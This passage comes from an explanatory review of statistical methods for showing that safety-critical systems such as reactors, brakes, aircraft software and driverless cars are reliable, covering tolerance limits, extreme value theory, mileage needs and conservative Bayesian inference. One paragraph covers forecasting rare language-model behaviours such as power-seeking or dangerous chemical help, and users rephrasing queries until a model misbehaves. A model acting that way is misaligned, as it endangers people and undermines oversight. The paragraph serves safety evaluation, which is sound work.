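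One of the 21 objects exceeded 100, so the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of exceeding 100 is 20.7% at 95% confidence. This bound is lower than all three of their figures and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Wilks' formula gives the same bound at 79.67, the second-highest reading, because only one object exceeds any limit between that reading and the highest.

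### Several limits at once

The methods can differ when a reactor has to meet several limits, and most of the published argument was about this case. The argument began over how many runs an owner needs when two outputs matter.

Wilks' method can be extended to two outputs by using the largest value of each as the sides of a box and claiming that the box contains 95% of all outcomes. The two values may come from different runs, so two runs can determine the box. Supporting the claim therefore takes 93 runs, as many as when the second-largest value is used as the limit for a single output. With three outputs, it takes 124 runs.

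Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, distinguish this "coverage" approach from "bracketing", in which each output's maximum must exceed that output's own 95% quantile. They show that the confidence depends on how strongly the outputs are correlated. If both outputs always reach their extremes in the same run, the problem is the same as for a single output. The full 93 runs are needed when the two outputs never reach their extremes in the same run.

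Wallis (2006), in *Evaluating the probability that the outputs of a computer code*, argued that the regulator has already set the limits and wants to know the probability that a run meets all of them, whereas the coverage approach solves a different problem. Wallis derived the confidence by Bayesian, hypothesis-testing and confidence-interval methods, and each gave the same expression, which does not depend on the number of limits. Pál and Makai had reached the same conclusion with the sign test. Wallis defended Wilks' approach only for a single output.

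Orechwa (2005) continued the exchange with *Comments on ‘Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes’*, a response to Nutt and Wallis, who replied the same year. Makai then commented on Wallis's 2006 paper, and Wallis (2007) answered in *Reply to M. Makai's comments on my paper*.

Mendizábal Sanz's book simplifies the problem by dividing each output by its own limit and keeping only the largest ratio from each run. A run meets every limit exactly when this ratio is below 1. The largest ratio from 59 runs is an ordinary 95/95 tolerance limit. If it is 0.93, the worst output in the worst run reached 93% of its limit. Comparing the tolerance limit with 1 gives the same decision as the joint sign test and also shows the margin.

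If nobody has set the limits yet, an engineer who wants to know how strong a component must be can still use the box to choose them, but this requires extra runs.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest value

A tolerance limit uses the sizes of the outputs, but it supports no stronger claim about the exceedance probability than the binomial bound does. If 59 runs all stay below a temperature limit, the exceedance probability is below 5% with 95% confidence, whether the highest result was one degree below the limit or 300. The engineer can infer a smaller probability from that distance only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

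The simplest choice is to fit a familiar curve to all the data, but this can underestimate the risk. In each of 5,000 trials, Blatman and colleagues drew ten values from a skewed distribution and fitted a normal curve to estimate the chance of exceeding a threshold. The true chance was 5%, and the estimate was too low in 68% of trials. With 30 values per trial, it was too low in 71%. The extra data did not help because a normal curve does not match the shape of a skewed distribution.

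*Extreme value theory* models only the tail of a distribution. It relies on the result that, for a wide class of smooth distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions.

1. Choose a threshold u. It must be high enough for the approximation to hold but low enough to leave a reasonable number of values above it.
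2. Fit the tail. The probability that a value already above u exceeds it by more than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that there is a value the output can never pass.
3. Extrapolate to the limit L. Multiply the share of values above u by the fitted probability of exceeding u by more than L − u.

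The analyst should then repeat the calculation with other thresholds to see whether the answer changes much.

Take the automatic brake again, with invented data. In 1,000 recorded demands, 50 called for deceleration of more than 5 m/s², and the excess over 5 averaged 0.8 m/s². With ξ at zero, the probability that a demand passes the car's capacity of 7 m/s² is 0.05 × e^(−2/0.8), or about 0.004. A better car might manage 10 m/s². With σ held at 0.8, the estimates for three values of ξ are:

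| Tail shape (ξ) | Probability of a demand above 7 m/s² | Probability of a demand above 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0066 | 0.0009 |

With 50 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data could easily be compatible with any of the three rows. Extrapolation becomes less reliable further from the data. The estimates differ by a factor of four near the data, but at 10 m/s² they range from zero to about one demand in 1,150.

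Reactor engineers have also used extreme value statistics. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues use them to derive tolerance limits, and report substantially better operating and safety margins than existing nuclear methods give, including on data from working reactors. They attribute the difference to how each method separates real variation in the reactor from error in the safety code. The larger margins therefore depend on how accurate that separation is.

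### Near misses and rare language-model behaviour

Road-safety researchers use the same reasoning to estimate crash frequency without waiting for crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, studied right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. Short gaps are near misses, and a gap of zero is a crash. They fitted a tail distribution to the shortest gaps and extended it to zero to estimate the expected number of crashes.

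Songchitruksa and Tarko then compared these estimates with crash records. The estimate fell within the confidence interval from the historical record at seven of twelve intersections. That is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but the test is fairly weak. An intersection with four recorded crashes has a 95% interval for the expected number of about 1.1 to 10.2, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall within it. Even so, perfect estimates would be expected to fall within 95% intervals at eleven or twelve of the intersections. They found large variances in their estimates and attributed them to the short observation period.

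Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to AI. A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. The model's output is partly random, so each query has its own probability of producing a given unwanted behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The researchers call this the *elicitation probability*. It serves the same purpose as a near miss, because a query with a probability of one in a million is closer to producing the behaviour than one with a probability of one in a trillion, even if neither does so during the test.

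One forecasting method takes the probability p that each query elicits an unwanted behaviour, converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and looks at the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. The method could predict unwanted behaviour, including power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested.

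This is more informative than a count of zero bad outputs, which would be the same for a model with many borderline queries and one with none. But the line describes only queries like those in the test. Users who rewrite their queries until the model misbehaves would produce a different tail.

### Failures without near misses

All these extrapolations assume that severe outcomes lie further along the same smooth curve as mild ones. That is plausible for braking demand, since speeds and distances vary continuously. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails because of specific, often obscure combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too high. A small change in input can switch a program from correct behaviour to complete failure, so there may be no near misses to learn from.

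Suppose that the better car, with its capacity of 10 m/s², has a software fault that makes the brakes fail to respond to the obstacle on one demand in 1,000, however gentle the required braking. The fault has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 recorded demands. In that case, the analyst would see a smooth tail, take ξ as zero and estimate a failure probability of one in 10,000, although the true probability would be about eleven times as high.

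The binomial bound does not have this weakness, because it makes no assumption about how failures arise. After 1,000 independent demands without a failure, it limits the pfd to 0.3% with 95% confidence, which is high enough to cover the fault. A language model could have a similar fault, where an unusual phrase sharply raises the chance of a harmful answer but nearby phrases have no effect. An assessor can reasonably extrapolate to estimate how often a demand will exceed a brake's physical capacity, but must count failures to bound the probability of all other failures.

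## Failure rates and the operation needed to show them

The example brake fails on one demand in a hundred, but demands are so rare that a failure causes a collision only about once in 5 million miles. A steering controller acts continuously. If it makes ten decisions a second and gets 99% right, it errs about every ten seconds. Such a system needs a far lower failure probability per decision, and therefore far more evidence.

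### Converting between measures

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through the conversion for aircraft software. Suppose that a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

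Solving for p gives p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt). Butler and Finelli take a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the mission has 360,000 inputs, so p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

Like the earlier formula for a series of demands, this one assumes a constant p and independent failures. Independence is doubtful for a controller, because readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a program that mishandles one will probably mishandle the next. If failures come in runs of 50, there are a fiftieth as many separate incidents as failures. The error is on the safe side, since P can't exceed Kt × p however the failures cluster. But an engineer who converts a mission requirement into a requirement per input may set a stricter one than the mission needs.

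Other conversions have their own assumptions:

| From | To | Calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfd | Failure rate | pfd × demands per hour or mile | Future demands are as frequent and as difficult as past ones |
| Failure rate per hour | Failure rate per mile | Divide by average speed | The mix of roads and speeds stays the same |
| Failure rate (λ) | Probability of no failure over exposure t | e^(−λt) | Constant rate |
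| Probability R of completing a mission of length t | Mean time between failures | t / (−ln R) | Constant rate |

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office, uses the last conversion to calculate that a howitzer needs a mean time between failures of about 62.5 hours to have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. If every howitzer instead wore out after exactly 62.5 hours, the mean would be the same, but a new howitzer would always complete its first three missions and fail during the fourth.

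According to the US National Academies, standard defence analyses assume that every unit has the same constant failure rate and that repairs leave a unit as good as new. These assumptions allow engineers to add up the hours from different units, so ten howitzers running for 100 hours each count the same as one running for 1,000.

### What each measure leaves out

Conversions need extra information because each measure omits something:

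| Measure | Severity of failures | Exposure | Margin to the limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety probability or pfd | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Failure rate | Hidden unless each severity has its own rate | Shown, but only as an average | Hidden | Hidden |
| Exceedance probability | Hidden beyond the limit | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Tolerance limit | Hidden for the worst outcomes | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
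| Probability of safe operation over a period | Hidden, as is the number of failures | Hidden if the period is in calendar time | Hidden | Shown |

Two vehicles with different brakes can each hit an obstacle once in 5 million miles, one at walking pace and the other at 60 km/h. Separate rates for minor and serious collisions would distinguish the brakes, but each rate would be estimated from fewer events.

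An average rate can also hide who bears the risk. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor warns about "risk hot-spots" and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars kill 40 of each over the same distance. The overall death rate is 20% lower for driverless cars, but they kill twice as many pedestrians. The contributor also objects to comparing driverless cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk conditions.

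### Exposure needed for a rate bound

The zero-failure formula has an equivalent for failure rates. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, an assessor needs e^(−λT), the probability of no failure over an exposure T at rate λ, to be at most 0.05. T must therefore be at least ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. For 99% confidence, it must be at least ln 100 / λ, or about 4.6/λ. To support its maker's claimed mean time between failures, a system must run without failure for about three times that long for 95% confidence, or 4.6 times for 99%.

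Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. For systems that operate continuously, the required hours without a failure are:

| Level | Failure rate per hour must be below | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Years for one unit at 95% |
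|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

A manufacturer with 10,000 units in constant use could accumulate the hours needed for SIL 4 in about three and a half years, but a new product has no such history. Ladkin notes that the standard sets these numerical targets for complete safety functions but sets no explicit targets for software, whose failures it treats as systematic rather than random.

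If failures occur, the assessor needs more exposure. The Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events at a constant rate, gives these multiples of the claimed mean time between failures:

| Failures allowed | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

Military testers often accept less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test-planning centre at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a "three times rule" that gives 80% confidence by allowing one failure in a test three times as long as the required mean time between failures. In the centre's example, a drone must average at least 100 hours between failures, and its developers hope for 200. A drone that averages 100 hours has a 20% chance of passing the 300-hour test, and one that averages 200 has a 44% chance of failing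 it.

### Showing that a car is safer than a human driver

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that the distance can be shorter if the assessor has strong evidence of safety before the road test.

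Less serious events happen more often, so showing their rates takes less driving. Showing that a vehicle matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. For the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it takes 1.6 million miles without a crash.

A test that allows no deaths would rarely detect a modest improvement in safety. In 275 million miles, cars as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average. Cars that were 20% safer would cause an average of 2.4, and would have only a 9% chance of causing none.

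To recognise these safer cars, an assessor must let deaths accumulate and compare the total with the human figure. If H is the human death rate and the cars are safer by a fraction A, they will on average cause AHn fewer deaths over n miles. The standard deviation of their own death count is √((1 − A)Hn). The expected saving is proportional to the distance, but the random variation grows only with its square root, so with enough driving the saving stands out. For 95% confidence, the saving must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

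n = 1.645² × (1 − A) / (A²H)

For a 20% improvement, n is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the safer cars about 43, but the cars would have only a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising this chance to 80% requires replacing 1.645 with 2.487, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Because A is squared in the denominator, smaller improvements take much more driving to detect. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

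*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the normal approximation behind these formulas is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, where a more exact calculation raises the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. But the approximation fails for large improvements. If the cars are 80% safer, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. A Poisson test that allows up to two deaths needs 578 million miles, and these cars would pass it 87% of the time. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

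The same paper cites estimates from Volvo of 5 billion miles for a 50% improvement and from the driving-technology company Mobileye of 30 billion miles for a 99.9% improvement. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles than showing that it is 99.9% safer, which would take 275 billion miles without a death at RAND's human death rate.

The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Crash rates are harder to compare because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock's adjusted human rate is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate, so a company that records every minor crash could appear more dangerous than it is when compared against the reported rate.

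A regulator could reduce the mileage by accepting cars that are no more than 20% worse than human drivers. If the cars were actually 20% better, RAND's formula would give 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The regulator could also count injuries or crashes instead of deaths. Detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, which is feasible for a large commercial fleet. But a car that has fewer minor crashes may not have fewer fatal ones.

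All these calculations assume that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. This is unrealistic, but another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the assumption as a way to check claims. If the mileage would be too small to support a claim even under the best possible conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Testing more copies, or testing faster

Aircraft requirements are much stricter than those for cars. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculate how long a test would run, on average, before the first failure:

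| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure is weak evidence. If the pass mark gives a good system a 5% chance of failing the test, a system ten times worse than required still passes about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test that allows no failures takes just as long at 95% confidence. For software, extra copies help only if they receive different inputs, since 10,000 copies that process the same data amount to one test.

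Testers could also feed inputs to the program faster than they arrive in real use. If each input takes R hours to test, the expected time to the first failure is about RKt/P. With a test time of a tenth of a second per input, the result depends heavily on how often the system receives inputs in service:

| Inputs in service | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
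| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli conclude that accelerated testing helps only with slow systems. Engineers can't lower the input rate to make testing easier, because an aircraft's flight controls need at least about ten inputs a second. Slow systems also tend to do more computing per input, and testers must check whether each answer is correct.

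Computing speed is now less of a barrier. If a simple flight controller now needs ten microseconds per input, the million-year test would take 114 years on one processor, or about four days on 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster and cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct, and more runs cannot settle either.

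What testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Requirements have also become stricter. The required pfd was 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor and 10⁻⁹ for that of a proposed successor.

### Fixing faults as they appear

Developers don't usually leave a faulty program alone during a long test. They fix each fault they find, and *reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to failure data from a command and control system:

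| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70.5 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time increased almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Once developers fix them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one brings a smaller improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

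Butler and Finelli extrapolate the trend for six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted line falls by a factor of about four per repair. Reaching 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ would take 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. If a system received one input a minute and was tested a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years. All these figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

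A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks, which is risky when the claim is about the version now in use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair from operation is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

The same problem affects driverless cars, whose developers update them often. Test drivers sometimes have to take over from the software. These takeovers, called *disengagements*, usually become rarer as the software improves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports that growth models can forecast this trend well enough to help plan road tests, but warns against using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. A bad update could sharply raise the accident rate, and the forecast would remain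 optimistic until failures appeared. Disengagements may also become rarer because drivers trust the car more and fail to notice danger.

### Combining several versions

Hardware engineers get very high reliability from ordinary parts by installing several and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Software engineers can try the same with three versions of a program written by separate teams. If each version fails on one input in a million and failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system then has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but testers need only verify the one-in-a-million rate for each version, which is a much weaker claim.

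But the result depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Different teams may make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

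Testing can reveal strong dependence between versions, but it can't rule out weaker dependence that rarely causes joint failures and still matters. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be hundreds of times more frequent than independence implies, yet a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing none. Experiments show some improvement from using several versions, so engineers have good reason to use them, but they can't justify an extreme reliability figure by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

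### An even chance of running as long again

A Bayesian calculation gives a simple rule for how far ahead a perfect record can support a prediction. Littlewood and Strigini assume almost no prior knowledge, treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. After a time t₀ without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). At any given λ, the probability of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

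probability of no failure in a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The same system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. For a 95% chance of surviving a given period, a system needs a failure-free record 19 times as long.

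This prior gives the same 95% bound on the failure rate as the classical calculation, about 0.003 failures per hour after 1,000 hours. The bound alone could easily give a false sense of security, because a system that fails at that rate has only a 5% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, since it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as being as plausible as one between zero and one. The usual alternative, a prior proportional to 1/λ, gives no usable prediction when the record has no failures. A more favourable prior supports a stronger claim, but a short test adds little to what the assessor already believed. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without a failure that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one must have believed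 before the test that the chance was 46%.

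## Adding evidence from before operation

Before a safety-critical system enters service, its makers have usually reviewed the design, analysed the code and run simulations, and they may have built similar systems. If assessors could count this evidence along with the operating record, they would need fewer hours or miles without a failure. But they have to express it as a number, and they can easily choose one that the evidence doesn't support.

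British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B reactor, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The plant has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. The software originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but nuclear experts could not agree that its development process, tests and code analysis justified that figure. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the new figure on evidence such as the quality of the development process, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

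Nobody had stated how confident the regulators were in either figure. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ would let them treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is valid. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is below y, and can say nothing more. As with the example brake, the worst case is that the system never works if the belief is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then y(1 − x) + x. To treat 10⁻³ as certain, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

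Even a few tests without a failure greatly reduce the worst-case failure probability, because they rule out a system that always fails. An expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 must allow for a failure probability of about 0.0105 before any tests, but only 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

### Confidence that comes from a curve

Engineers rarely have enough evidence to specify the complete prior that ordinary Bayesian inference requires. Statisticians therefore often choose a mathematically convenient distribution and adjust it to match the few beliefs the engineers hold.

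Suppose that a company is 90% confident that its driverless cars will cause at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for US human drivers in 2013. An exponential distribution can match this belief, but the probability of exceeding a given rate then shrinks tenfold with each further 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The probability that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers is therefore 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before they have driven a mile. The company believed only that it had a 10% chance of missing its target and had no view on how badly it might miss, so the near-certainty that any miss would be small comes from the choice of distribution.

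A long record with many failures would correct for a poor choice of curve. But safety assessors usually have few failures or none, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that their conclusions are then very sensitive to whatever the curve adds.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) so that assessors could use partial beliefs without inventing the rest. It has four steps:

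1. State only the beliefs about the failure probability that the evidence justifies.
2. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs.
3. Update each prior with the operating record.
4. Report the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives.

There are infinitely many such priors, but assessors don't have to search through them, because a theorem identifies the worst one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) published the version for a bound on the failure probability in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Let ε be the developers' target for the probability of failure per mile, and a the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it. The assessor wants to claim a weaker bound, b. After n independent miles without a failure, the lowest posterior confidence in b is

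a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

A car with failure probability x has probability (1 − x)^n of a perfect record, so a perfect record favours safer cars. The prior that gives the claim the least support therefore puts probability a at ε, the highest failure probability the stated belief allows for acceptable cars, and the remaining 1 − a just above b, where unacceptable cars are safest. It puts nothing between ε and b, because any probability there would count in favour of the claim. Applying Bayes' theorem to these two points gives the formula.

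The two-point prior sets a minimum level of confidence in the claim. Anyone who accepts the stated belief, the record and the assumption of independent miles should be at least this confident, whatever else they believe. The prior is not meant to be realistic, since nobody would seriously believe that a car must have one of two exact failure rates.

### The 69-million-mile example

Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to the company's target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. They take a as 0.9 and b as the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For rates this small, the distance needed for a posterior confidence c is very nearly

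n = ln[c(1 − a) / ((1 − c)a)] / (b − ε)

For 95% confidence the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747. Dividing it by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69.2 million miles without a death, which agrees with their figure of 69 million. RAND's classical calculation requires 275 million.

Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The 69 million miles only reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the road test by itself is weak evidence. The result therefore depends heavily on a:

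| Prior confidence (a) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 476 million | 19% |
| 0.50 | 273 million | 68% |
| 0.70 | 194 million | 83% |
| 0.80 | 144 million | 89% |
| 0.90 | 69 million | 95% |
| 0.94 | 18 million | 97% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 98% |

Zhao and colleagues also report the 476 million miles for a = 0.1. Lowering a from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the distance. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test. Below a prior confidence of about 49%, CBI requires more driving than the classical method.

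The target matters much less. If the company were 90% confident only that its cars were ten times safer than human drivers, rather than a hundred times, it would need 76 million miles instead of 69 million. If it were 90% confident only that they were twice as safe, it would need 137 million. A company that wants to shorten its road test should therefore look for strong evidence that its cars meet a modest target rather than weaker evidence that they meet an ambitious one.

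A modest target limits what the company can claim later. No amount of driving can support a bound below the target ε, because the stated belief doesn't specify how far below ε the true rate might be. Bounds just above ε also take a lot of driving to support. With a = 0.9, CBI needs more miles than the classical method for any bound less than about a third above ε.

The same reduction in required miles applies to less demanding systems. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, the target might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence in the target, the robot needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical method.

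### More detailed beliefs

An assessor may be able to divide the possible values of the pfd into intervals and state a probability for each. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gives a general solution for this case, where the claim is that the software will handle a given number of future demands without a failure. The worst prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a full prior.

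The paper compares CBI with the uniform prior, which many people regard as neutral, by counting the successful demands needed before the software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor using the uniform prior needs 4,602. The CBI assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 successful demands.

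The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior within the intervals. The uniform prior gives most of its probability to very unreliable software, which a short test would easily expose. The worst prior puts nearly all of its probability at a pfd of about one in 4,200. Software with that pfd often passes thousands of tests and still has about a 1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands.

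### The probability of perfection

Engineers sometimes have grounds to believe that the system contains no faults that could cause failures of the severity in question. The probability they give to this is called the *probability of perfection*. A flight control program with a spelling mistake in its maintenance log could still be perfect in this sense.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of software assurance is to increase confidence that the software has no faults. Assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code, and checking that they agree. This work does not measure how often the program will fail in use. Assessors don't expect it to reveal faults either, since finding one so late would cast serious doubt on the whole development process. The aviation software standard DO-178C,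 for example, sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software, Level A, and 26 for Level D. On this account, the extra objectives make assessors more confident that the software is free of faults.

As with the earlier brake that had a 90% probability of having no fault, the probability that such software survives is at least its probability of perfection, however many demands it faces. This makes probability of perfection useful for claims about long periods.

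The CBI theorem covers perfection when ε is zero. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If demands are independent, about 21,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴, compared with about 30,000 for the classical method. In the car example, replacing the target with perfection reduces the 69 million miles by less than a million. The main advantage of using perfection is that it removes the lower limit on the bounds that testing can support.

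Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to justify a belief in perfection than a belief in a tiny failure rate. An engineer can point to a simple function, a simple design and a formal verification, and conclude that the developers may have got the system completely right. Claiming that a system is too complex to be correct but will almost never fail requires quite different evidence, and people are known to be poor at estimating such extreme probabilities. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety arguments, also uses confidence that a system has no faults as an input to CBI.

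Testing can do little to strengthen confidence that a system is perfect, however. Of the priors that CBI has to consider, the worst for this claim makes a faulty system's fault so rare that no feasible test would trigger it. If an expert begins 10% confident that the system is perfect and 99% confident that its pfd is below 0.0005, the expert's guaranteed confidence in perfection never exceeds about 10.1%, no matter how many demands the system handles without failure. Bishop and colleagues conclude that enough successful demands can bring confidence in perfection arbitrarily close to certainty, however weak it was at first. That is true for any one prior, but not across all the priors that CBI has to consider. They calculate their figure for confidence in perfection with the prior that is worst for a different claim, about failure on the next demand.

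The same mistake is possible with any CBI result, because each claim has its own worst-case prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that using one claim's worst-case prior for another claim always gives an optimistic result.

### Components that are expected to err

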